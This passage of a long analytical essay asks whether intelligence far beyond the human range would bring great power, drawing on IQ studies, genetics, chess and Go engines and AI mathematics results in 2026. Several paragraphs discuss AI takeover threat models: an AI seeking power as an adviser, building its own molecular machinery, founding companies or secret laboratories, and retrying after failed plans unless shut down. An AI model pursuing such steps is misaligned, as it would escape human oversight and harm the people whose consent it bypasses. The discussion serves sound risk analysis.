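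A leader can also use other people's ability. Suppose ten advisers, chosen at random from the population, each propose a plan as good as their own ability allows. The best plan will come, on average, from someone about 1.5 SD above the mean, and a leader of only average ability can adopt it if they can recognise it. A leader who can't judge the plans and picks at random gains nothing. Leaders' test scores therefore understate the ability behind their decisions, and a leader's modest score does not show that the organisation had little use for cleverness.

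### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman's comparison with the weather implies that the range of useful foresight grows with the logarithm of accuracy, so returns diminish steeply. If small errors in a planner's picture of the world double every month, a planner whose picture starts out 1,000 times more accurate can see about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A planner whose picture starts out a million times more accurate can see only about 20 months further ahead.

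Ten extra months could still be decisive against a rival who lacks them. Long-term success also does not always require long-term prediction, since a planner can revise the plan as events unfold. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10%, the first will be 1.7 times as large after 30 years, even if neither looks more than a year ahead. Making many small decisions a little better could produce that difference.

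A reader of the essay also objected to its sharp line between technical work and leadership. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Good software engineers also plan far ahead. If long plans are common in work that clearly rewards ability, the length of a plan alone cannot explain why leaders score lower than doctors.

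Barak and Edelman mainly compare an AI that makes its own long-term plans with people who have AI tools for shorter tasks. Grace makes a similar point and suggests that built-in ability helps most with quick, frequent tasks. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head may spend less on groceries, but anyone buying a house can use a calculator. On this view, people with good tools might keep up with an independent AI on the decisions that matter most.

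The history of chess counts against that hope. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and they presume that the human partner would now be unnecessary. Running a company, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or agreed way to win, so people may remain useful there for longer, though having the tools would not guarantee that they could still add anything.

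### Differences between people and between species

Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet is that the most and least able people are almost the same kind of thinker. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained much new machinery. If a mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal, and people differ mostly in how well the shared machinery works. Yudkowsky says Chollet's reasoning would imply that no human could walk on the Moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

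The reply refutes any claim that the best humans mark the limit of what intelligence can do. It does not establish that intelligence beyond theirs would bring great power, because much of the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from shared knowledge.

Grace also questions whether human differences are so small. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which implies odds of 100,000 to one in a game between them. The gap between an amateur and someone playing random moves may be 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range could be as wide as the range below it. If people differ that much, a strong effect of intelligence on power should be visible among them. But practice accounts for much of the difference between chess players, so their ratings may exaggerate how much people differ in ability.

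The dispute then depends on how likely we would be to find few geniuses in power if far greater minds could gain control. Yudkowsky thinks a world in which von Neumann was no more impressive than he actually was could easily also be one in which a mind a million times faster would be extremely powerful. Suppose the chance of finding few geniuses in power is 90% if far greater minds would be powerful and 100% if they would not. Finding few should then barely change anyone's opinion. Neither side has measured the first figure, but if it were 20%, the same observation would favour the sceptics five to one.

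They also disagree about to what extent human thinking limits progress. Chollet says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology, and he guesses that they would progress 50 times faster. If thinking and waiting happen one after the other, that guess implies that researchers now spend only about 2% of their time waiting for computers or anything else that would not speed up. If they spend 20% of their time waiting, they could never progress more than five times faster.

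Yudkowsky also doubts that one mind must lose to many. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. But a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, while thousands of people building a dam can all work at once. Kasparov's win shows how badly people can combine their thinking, but it doesn't show how far one mind could outdo an organisation that divides its work well.

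### Working through institutions or around them

A machine that needs votes, contracts or a salary depends on people's permission. The evidence from Sweden is most relevant here, because it shows that voters and boards put great weight on qualities other than cognitive ability. They could also refuse to appoint a machine at all. Grace adds that people may prefer a less capable system if they can't check the aims of a more capable one, since employing it would be risky even if it behaved well.

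The explanations for why few geniuses hold power would be less reassuring about such a machine. Geniuses are rare, but a company could make as many copies of a machine as it could afford to run. If equal numbers of machines and people competed for the same posts, and each machine had five times a person's chance, machines would win about 83% of them. Many able people don't want to rule, but someone could build or instruct a machine to seek power. The machine would still need followers, and Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much in winning people over, since even a clever person struggles to talk a dog into giving up a bone. Experiments on persuasion by AI test that doubt more directly.

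A machine might also gain power as an adviser, without holding any office. If its advice were usually better than the leader's judgement, a leader who ignored it would fall behind rivals who followed it. Barak and Edelman propose keeping people in charge by having them choose among recommendations that the AI can justify with a measure they understand, such as revenue. That safeguard works only while the leader can judge the justification and has time to reject the advice.

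Evidence from executives' test scores would hardly apply to a machine that did not need human institutions. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that learns to design proteins of any shape, uses them to build its own molecular machinery, and no longer needs most of what the human economy produces. His comparison between species is strongest in this case, because humans did not need chimpanzees' consent to transform the world. But the machine would first need laboratories, materials and money, and it would probably have to get them from people. Barak and Edelman list founding companies, winning political campaigns and building laboratories in secret among the steps that a takeover might require. Opponents with their own AI tools could try to stop the machine at each step.

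Another reader of their essay replied that an AI needs only one long-term plan to work, while the sceptics are right only if every such plan fails. The strength of this point depends on whether the AI can try again after a failure. If it could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success. If people shut it down after the first failure, its chance would be 10%.

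## Extrapolating from the human range to greater intelligence

Nearly everyone in the studies of earnings, invention and leadership scores within four standard deviations of the average. Using those studies to forecast what a far more able machine could do requires extending the relation between ability and results well beyond that range. Many very different extensions would fit even perfect data on people.

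### A scale without units

IQ scores rank people but do not measure an amount of anything. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts them with grams and litres, which have a true zero, so that 100 grams is twice 50 grams. IQ has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, and "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the scale.

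Early testers calculated IQ as a ratio. They divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Modern scores are based on a person's rank among other people instead, because the ratio fails for adults. A 30-year-old who performs like an average 45-year-old is not unusually clever.

Equal gaps in IQ may not be equal gaps in ability, as Beaujean and colleagues warned. Haier says, for example, that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136.

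Unless equal steps on an intelligence scale represent equal differences in ability, the same results can show constant, diminishing or increasing returns, depending on how the scale is spaced. Suppose people at the average and at one, two and three SDs above it solve 10, 20, 30 and 40 problems a year. Plotted against IQ, these results form a straight line. But suppose the scores reflect some quantity in the brain that doubles with each SD, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Each extra unit of it then adds 10 problems, then 5, then 2.5, so returns diminish. If the quantity instead rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, problems are added at a rate of 20 per unit, then 40, then 80, so returns increase.

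If results stopped improving at an IQ of 120, however, the graph would be flat above that point no matter how the scale was stretched. Ranks are therefore enough to test for a threshold, but they cannot show whether returns to some underlying quantity increase or diminish.

Haier hopes that physical measures, such as response times in milliseconds, will eventually provide a scale with a true zero, but says that none yet exists for intelligence. Response times would give "twice as fast" a clear meaning, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not necessarily twice as good at physics.

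### Three curves that agree about people

Suppose researchers settle the question of scale by agreeing to measure ability in SDs. Let x be ability in SDs above the average and y be some outcome, such as the logarithm of earnings, also in SDs. The table compares a straight line with two curves. The first curve, which uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), levels off and never exceeds 3. The second, which uses the hyperbolic sine (sinh), eventually grows exponentially.

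| Ability, x | y = 0.3x | y = 3 tanh(0.1x) | y = 3 sinh(0.1x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 15 | 3.0 | 223 |

At three SDs above the mean, which only about one person in 740 exceeds, the curves differ by at most 0.04. At 20 SDs the highest curve is nearly four times the lowest, and at 50 SDs it is about 74 times the lowest.

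No existing study could tell these curves apart. If the levelling curve were true, its bend would account for only about 0.0006% of the variation in the outcome. Researchers would need about 1.3 million people for an 80% chance of detecting that bend, and about 4.7 million for the bend in the accelerating curve. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* had 48,558 participants. The average contribution of its curved terms was tiny, but still about 180 times that of the levelling curve's bend. The nearly straight lines in that study fit all three columns equally well. The Swedish military records used to study chief executives cover about 1.3 million men, but their nine-point scale cannot separate the ablest men from one another.

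Errors in testing can also make a straight-line relationship look as if it bends. Haier notes that measurement error is often larger for high scores. Suppose error makes up 10% of the variation in most scores but 20% near the top. People who score three SDs above average would then have an average true ability of about 2.4 SDs instead of 2.7. On the straight line, their expected outcome would drop from 0.81 to 0.72. That drop of 0.09 is more than three times the gap between the straight line and the levelling curve.

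Relations between ability and outcomes also tend to curve where there are fewest people. Gladstone and Barrett found that the relation between ability and wealth was linear for most of their sample and curved mainly among the least and most able.

Researchers could distinguish the three curves if they had error-free tests of everyone alive. They still could not rule out a curve that follows the straight line up to the most able living person and then flattens or rises steeply. Among eight billion people, that person would be about 6.3 SDs above average, with an IQ of about 195.

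A sudden change in returns exactly at the top of the human range would be a strange coincidence, though. Food supplies and the width of the birth canal probably helped to limit human brains, and neither has anything to do with how hard physics is. We can therefore reasonably expect returns to continue for some distance above the best humans. The same reasoning is much weaker at 20 SDs, because returns could change gradually before that point.

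### Repairs and better designs

People may also differ in ability for reasons that have little to do with how a machine would surpass them. AI Impacts compares people to a yard full of rocket cars built to one design. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, but others barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. Fixing a slow car might take an afternoon, whereas building the first fast one took centuries of engineering. Comparing the cars shows how much speed a repair adds, but not how hard it would be to design a better car or how fast that car would go.

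Harmful mutations could produce the same pattern in brains. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them slowly. If a fraction u of the copies of a gene acquires a fault each generation, and carriers have a fraction s fewer offspring, the fault settles at a frequency of about u/s. If u is one in 100,000, that frequency is 0.1% when s is 1%, and 1% when s is 0.1%. With thousands of genes involved, some people will have many more faults than others. These differences would arise whether a better brain was easy to design or impossible.

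*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) gives some evidence for this picture. Hsu, a physicist, estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants account for normal differences in ability, and that the rarer version of each usually lowers ability. In an illustrative model, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants and someone three standard deviations below average has about 1,100. Even someone three standard deviations above average has about 900, or nine-tenths of the average number.

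The estimate of 10,000 is rough. Hsu compared pairs of people and looked for extra genetic differences between those whose scores were further apart. He found a signal of about 40 sites per SD of ability, but any two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 sites, and the remaining statistical noise was 50 to 100 sites. Separate evidence supports the direction of the effects. Pairs of people who both scored below average differed from each other at more sites than pairs who both scored above it, as they would if low scorers had more of the rare variants.

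If Hsu's model is right, the return to one SD of ability among people is the return to having about 30 fewer faults. Some of those faults may also harm health or stamina, which affect earnings in other ways. A machine would differ from people in design, speed and size, so the return to having fewer faults may be a poor guide to the effects of those differences.

Some human differences may still come from improvements. The ancient DNA from Europe and the Near East suggests that variants linked to higher scores were still becoming more common a few thousand years ago. AI Impacts accepts that if changes in the brain's architecture were quickly making people more intelligent, this would be evidence that better designs are fairly easy to find.

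### How wide the human range is

The value of human evidence also depends on how much of the whole scale of intelligence people occupy. Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on that scale. If he is right, differences among people show only a very short stretch of the curve relating intelligence to its returns.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that on many tasks the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The most productive scientists in a laboratory often publish at least ten times as much as the least productive. Human bodies, like human brains, are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

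Machines also took decades to pass through the human range in several games. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to climb from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to get most of the way from beginner to top professional. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994.

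How wide the human range looks depends strongly on the task. Putnam problems are meant to separate strong mathematics students, so most adults would score zero, and so would any chimpanzee. The whole scale of marks falls within the human range because of how the examiners chose the questions. A test of recognising cats would make the human range look tiny, since almost everyone would get nearly full marks. Practice widens the range further in chess and running.

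Yudkowsky's diagram fits how similar human brains are in design, whereas AI Impacts measures how much people differ in performance. Both can be right, because one broken part can greatly reduce performance while barely changing the design.

Programs took decades to cross the human range in games, which is good evidence that the similarity of human brains does not guarantee a quick crossing. But AI Impacts doubts that the width of the range is strong evidence about the pace of AI progress. Harmful mutations would make people differ considerably whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve, so the differences among them barely favour either view. The game records also come from programs that people improved, so they would be a poorer guide to progress that came mostly from machines redesigning themselves.

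### Brain size and von Neumann

Brain size is one of the few resources that vary measurably among people, so one might use it to estimate what a larger machine would gain. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Most reasonable analyses gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Deary and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.276, from a single sample of 18,426 people in Britain.

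With a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, people whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 3.6 IQ points higher. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours. If one SD of human brain volume is about 10% of the average, the chimpanzee's brain is 7.5 SDs below the human mean, and extending the slope that far predicts an IQ of about 73. Chimpanzees would do far worse than that on any test written for people. Their brains differ from ours in organisation as well as size, and the human slope misses most of the difference in ability. The slope could be just as misleading for a machine that is both larger than a human brain and organised differently.

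Yudkowsky also thinks these correlations reveal little about what extra brain tissue does, because good nutrition and freedom from parasites in childhood could raise both brain size and IQ. He draws firmer conclusions from single cases such as von Neumann, who apparently did not need a brain even twice the normal size to produce far more than twice the average scientific output. Yudkowsky infers that factors other than size can greatly increase what a brain of ordinary size achieves, not that a little extra tissue brings enormous gains.

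The same approach can refute extreme claims in both directions. Some people already have brains 25% larger than average, so an increase of that size does not automatically produce superintelligence. The step from australopiths to modern humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against theories in which each small gain in intelligence always takes exponentially more hardware. The evidence on brain size rules out very little between those extremes.

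### Adding up the favourable variants

Genetics offers another way to extrapolate beyond the human range. Each unfavourable variant lowers ability slightly, so a person with none of them might be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

Suppose variants at N sites have equal effects that add up, each person has an unfavourable variant at any given site with probability p, and upbringing makes no difference. People then have Np unfavourable variants on average, with an SD of √(Np(1−p)). Removing all of them would raise the average person by √(Np/(1−p)) SDs. If N is 10,000, the gain is 100 SDs when p is one half, 33 when p is 10%, and 25 when p is about 6%.

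Hsu estimates a gain of about 100 SDs for a person with essentially every favourable variant, and has elsewhere suggested an upper bound of 25. A gain of 25 SDs would mean an IQ of 475. Ranked against other people, someone with that score would be one in about 10¹³⁷, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The number therefore describes a total of genetic effects rather than a rank among real people.

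Breeders have made changes of this size in plants and animals. Hsu cites an experiment in which more than 100 generations of selection produced strains of maize whose oil content differed by 32 times the original SD. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while some farm breeds lay almost one a day. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 LessWrong post by GeneSmith, the co-founder of a gene-editing company, says breeders have made chickens about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors. A person 40 SDs taller than average would be 14 feet tall. Most of the chickens' weight increase came from combining genetic variants that already existed.

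The post compares selecting embryos for such variants with editing an embryo. Choosing the best of 10 embryos would add about 6 IQ points, and choosing the best of 500 would add only about 12. Making 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50 points. The authors raised that estimate to about 85 after correcting mistakes in their model.

Critics of the post's statistics on LessWrong accepted much of it but doubted the figures for IQ. Their main objection was about how the effects of variants combine. Each variant might, for example, add one point to IQ or multiply it by 1.01. A third possibility, added here for comparison, is that each variant closes 1% of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 200.

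| Variants, starting from an IQ of 100 | Each adds 1 point | Each multiplies IQ by 1.01 | Each closes 1% of the gap to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 105.1 | 104.9 |
| 500 | 600 | 14,477 | 199.3 |

People differ by few enough variants that all three rules would fit the data about equally well. The rules' predictions would differ substantially only for someone with far more favourable variants than anyone alive.

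A helpful change can also become harmful if there is too much of it. The critics imagined 100 genetic variants that each raise the level of a brain chemical. The average person has seven of them, 15 would be ideal, and nobody has more than 15. Every variant would look beneficial in a study of the population, but a child with all 100 would have far too much of the chemical.

Hsu's own explanation of why effects appear to add up supports this worry. Hsu points out that genes can interact strongly while differences between people still look additive. If two unfavourable variants are each present in 1% of people, only one person in 10,000 has both, so any interaction between them hardly affects the results. But removing rare faults is safer in this respect than adding rare improvements, because most pairs of normal versions already occur together in many people. If every fault has a frequency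 of 10%, for example, 81% of people have the normal version at both of any two sites.

Another objection was that a variant can be correlated with higher IQ without causing it. For example, a variant that makes parents more attentive might raise their children's IQ scores. Editing it into an embryo would not raise that child's score, though it might raise the scores of that child's own children. GeneSmith estimated such indirect effects at about 18%. One critic guessed that two-thirds of the apparent effects were not causal, which would reduce a gain of 50 points to about 17.

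In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modelled similar edits for disease, not IQ. They expected real results to fall short of their predictions. Researchers know very few of the causal variants for common diseases with certainty. If two of ten edited variants were not causal, the change in a trait such as blood pressure would be about a fifth smaller than predicted. Studies also tend to exaggerate the effects of the variants they single out, because variants whose estimates are too high by chance are more likely to be chosen. An overestimate of 10% would reduce the result by 10%.

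They also warn that most variants affect several traits, so a large change in one trait may harm others or even make an embryo unviable. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) made a similar objection to Hsu's plan, comparing it to a novice's attempt to design a car for speed alone. Nearly every part of a car affects its speed, and most parts have other jobs. The post overstates the point by treating 10,000 variants as half of all human genes, since several variants can affect the same gene. Still, GeneSmith acknowledges that modern broiler chickens are unhealthy after generations of selection for meat, but argues that parents would put more weight on health than farmers do.

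GeneSmith replied to the doubts about additivity with the example of Shawn Bradley, a basketball player about seven standard deviations above average in height. Bradley's genome contains an extreme number of variants that increase height, so the effects seem to keep adding up that far out. This is some evidence of additivity for height, but researchers chose Bradley because he was tall. A fair test would start with people who have extreme genetic scores for height and count how many are as tall as predicted.

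The breeding results are evidence that large changes are possible, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict them in one step. Breeders test each generation before producing the next, so harmful combinations die out. GeneSmith accepts this and recommends keeping the first edited children mostly within the range of natural human variation.

Breeders also measure traits in physical units. Forty SDs of chicken weight is a definite number of grams, but no test could confirm an IQ gain of 25 SDs. A commenter in *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies* objects that figures such as 5, 7 or 20 SDs are misleading because nobody has enough data on the extremes. Even if the figure of 25 SDs were right, it would not show what a person that able could discover or control.

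### When the minds themselves change

A relation can also break down because the conditions that produced it change. Economists learned this in the 1970s from the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment was lower. When the US Federal Reserve tried to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters should model the preferences, technology and constraints that produce such a pattern, because the pattern itself may not hold when policy changes.

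Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to minds. Moore's Law, under which computing speed doubled about every 18 months, describes progress by human engineers who always thought at the same speed. If the engineers ran on the computers they designed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that forecast, because physical limits would intervene, but he thinks it would be odd for progress to continue at exactly the old pace when the researchers were a million times faster and could do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

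Human studies of ability have the same problem. In Sweden, an extra SD of ability goes with about 20% higher earnings, in a labour market where able workers are scarce and nobody can copy them. If a company could run a million copies of an able worker, pay for that kind of work might collapse even as far more problems were solved. People with high and low scores also have similar lifespans and hands, and roughly similar thinking speeds. The studies therefore estimate the return to ability with all of these nearly fixed, and a machine could change several of them at once.

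The economist Robin Hanson defends extrapolating from measured trends. He draws on research on the "outside view", which means forecasting a project from the results of similar ones and ignoring its details. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips. Hanson thinks detailed stories about superintelligence invite the same overconfidence as imagining those trips. He writes that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories, so a new concept should first prove useful on familiar problems.

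Hanson bases his own forecast on the history of growth, which became much faster after each of four rare transitions: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the timing and size of these transitions, he inferred in 2008 that another might come within a century and that the economy would then double every week to month.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, chose Moore's Law, and Hanson chose economic transitions. Someone else chose beliefs that a new world was coming, which have so far always been wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works for this year's Christmas shopping because it closely resembles last year's, but much less well when the thing being forecast differs from every earlier case.

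Yudkowsky also argued that Hanson's models of an economy of copied human minds leave out faster, larger and better-designed minds, so the models' estimates will be too low. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean treating it as negligible, since every useful model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this in general but still thought the omission biased the estimates in a predictable direction.

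Hanson's comparison is less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than Moore's Law is, because two of its four transitions brought new kinds of mind. But four events spread over 600 million years are weak evidence for a forecast as precise as a week to a month. Yudkowsky concedes that his own model gives only a direction, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The Lucas critique alone doesn't establish a direction, because a relation that stops holding could change either way. Faster engineers are a specific reason to expect faster chip design, until factories and experiments limit its speed. There is no equally clear argument about how pay or power would change with ability among minds unlike ours.

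### Inferences that survive

The clearest conclusion that does not depend on how the curve continues is that extra ability remains useful above an IQ of 120. A threshold there would be visible however the scale was stretched. Results in science and invention keep improving within the top 1%, and there is weaker evidence further out. Hsu cites a 1952 study by the psychologist Anne Roe of 64 eminent scientists, whose median scores on difficult tests were around four SDs above average, compared with about two for most research scientists. The exact figure is doubtful because only about one person in 30,000 scores above four SDs, so a typical sample of a few thousand people contains nobody to compare them with.

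Human achievements also set a lower bound on what intelligence can do. Von Neumann did his work with a brain of about normal size that ran on about 20 watts. A machine that matched him on every task could do at least as much with the same tools and colleagues, and its owners could run many copies of it.

The three curves illustrate what such a bound can establish. If more ability never makes results worse, the outcome at 20 SDs is at least 0.9, the straight line's value at three. If returns also diminish beyond three SDs, the outcome is at most 6.0, the line's value at 20. If they increase, it is more than 6.0. Human data supply the 0.9 and the slope of the line, but they do not show whether the outcome would be above or below 6.0. Chollet's argument from the modest power of geniuses therefore cannot establish a low ceiling, nor can the achievements of geniuses establish explosive returns.

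## Tasks on which machines exceed the best humans, and their limits

Machines already outperform every human at chess, Go and solving many open problems in mathematics. In forecasting and persuasion, their performance is much closer to that of skilled people. These tasks provide the only direct evidence about results beyond the human range, but each covers only part of what people mean by intelligence.

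### Chess and Go

The Elo system converts a difference in rating into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. An advantage of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 points gives 99%. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from 2014. Rating lists put the best chess programs at about 3,600. Those ratings come mostly from games between programs, so the gap between them and human ratings is approximate.

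Extra computation raises a chess engine's rating by less and less. In 2016 the engine tester Andreas Strangmüller matched Komodo 9.3 against a copy of itself with half as much thinking time. In the fastest games, the doubled time added 144 Elo points. As he kept doubling both sides' time, the advantage shrank at every step, and the eighth doubling added only 51. Together, the eight doublings multiplied the thinking time by 256 and added 766 points, 490 of them from the first four.

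Draws help to explain the decline. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and strong engines often draw even when one is better. If an engine drew 98% of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 51%, an advantage of only 7 Elo points. Organisers of engine tournaments now start games from lopsided positions to give the better engine a chance to win.

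Games in which the engine starts without a piece show how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it played each game without one of its knights. Since 2024, versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, trained specifically to play with missing pieces, have beaten grandmasters in fast games with the same handicap. An ordinary engine rates each move by the best replies to it, so when it is a knight down it rates every move as bad and has little basis for choosing the one that a person will find hardest to answer.

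The same extra piece was therefore enough to beat one superhuman engine but not another. However skilled, a player left with only a king cannot win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

In Go, the weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones before the game starts. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the program Fine Art in 2018 despite a two-stone handicap. Lee Sedol, a former world champion, won one game and lost one against the program HanDol in 2019 with the same handicap. Machines were clearly better than the best humans, but their advantage was worth only a few stones on a board with 361 points.

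A program that is superhuman on average can also have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit mistakes by KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the new program. It won by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. An Elo rating predicts results against typical opponents, but may be badly wrong against someone who has studied a particular weakness.

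### Open problems in mathematics

Machines have recently solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

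The pace then increased sharply. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

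The largest single release, from OpenAI on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. The company said that almost every result came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

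One of the results excludes a large region in which the Riemann hypothesis could have failed. The hypothesis holds that all the important zeros of a certain function have a real part of exactly ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver at the edge of the range from 0 to 1. The model proved that no such zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the range.

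### Better reasoning or more attempts?

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results. The model made progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. This low rate matters little in mathematics, because a computer can check a Lean proof and a failed attempt does no harm. It would matter much more in a field where testing each idea took a year in a laboratory.

The cost of each success also depends on how many attempts fail. In July, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If four out of five attempts had failed, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, would have been up to $10,000.

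Machines can also do far more work on each attempt than a person could in the same time. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or fragments of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 0.75 to 15 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week reads 600,000 words a week, so each result took the equivalent of between about one week and six months of reading. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together took the equivalent of between 100 and 2,000 years. That is between five months and nine years for each of the 234 full solutions. By this crude measure, the model may have needed about as much work per solution as a good mathematician.

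More attempts help only if each has a reasonable chance of success. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution if each has a 1% chance, but will almost certainly fail if each has a one-in-a-million chance. In 2025, AI companies could already run many copies of fast systems, but those systems still did worse than professors. Most of the improvement in 2026 therefore probably came from a higher chance of success per attempt, although the companies may also have spent more on each attempt.

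Of the 372 October results, 78, or 21%, were counterexamples. djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. One might expect most results to be counterexamples if the machines were mainly searching by trial and error, since a single case can disprove a general claim. Counterexamples can also require insight. In *Brute intelligence*, benn reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said one counterexample could not have been found by brute force. benn suggests a process between brute force and insight, in which a system forms a theory, tests it and tries again many times.

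Breadth of knowledge seems to be part of the machines' advantage. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart". The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis also combined two existing methods. Someone who knows 100 techniques can try 4,950 pairs of them, while someone who knows 1,000 can try 499,500, about 100 times as many. A system still needs good judgement to avoid wasting time on useless combinations.

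Some solutions departed further from the methods people use. Claude solved a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since 1979. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, doubts that a human mathematician would ever have thought of using the same tools.

Speed probably mattered too, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft was still incomplete, but if Masullo can finish it, the machine will have proved a theorem that an unaided human could also prove, only somewhat sooner.

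Even major success in mathematics may bring limited gains elsewhere. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's results, though he expected some to follow if people understood the new ideas in them. It is also uncertain how far the underlying ability extends. *Understanding AI* suggests that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. According to Ord, this might happen because much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

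### Forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that other tasks will follow the pattern of chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that these tasks involve much unavoidable error and that skilled people already perform close to the limit.

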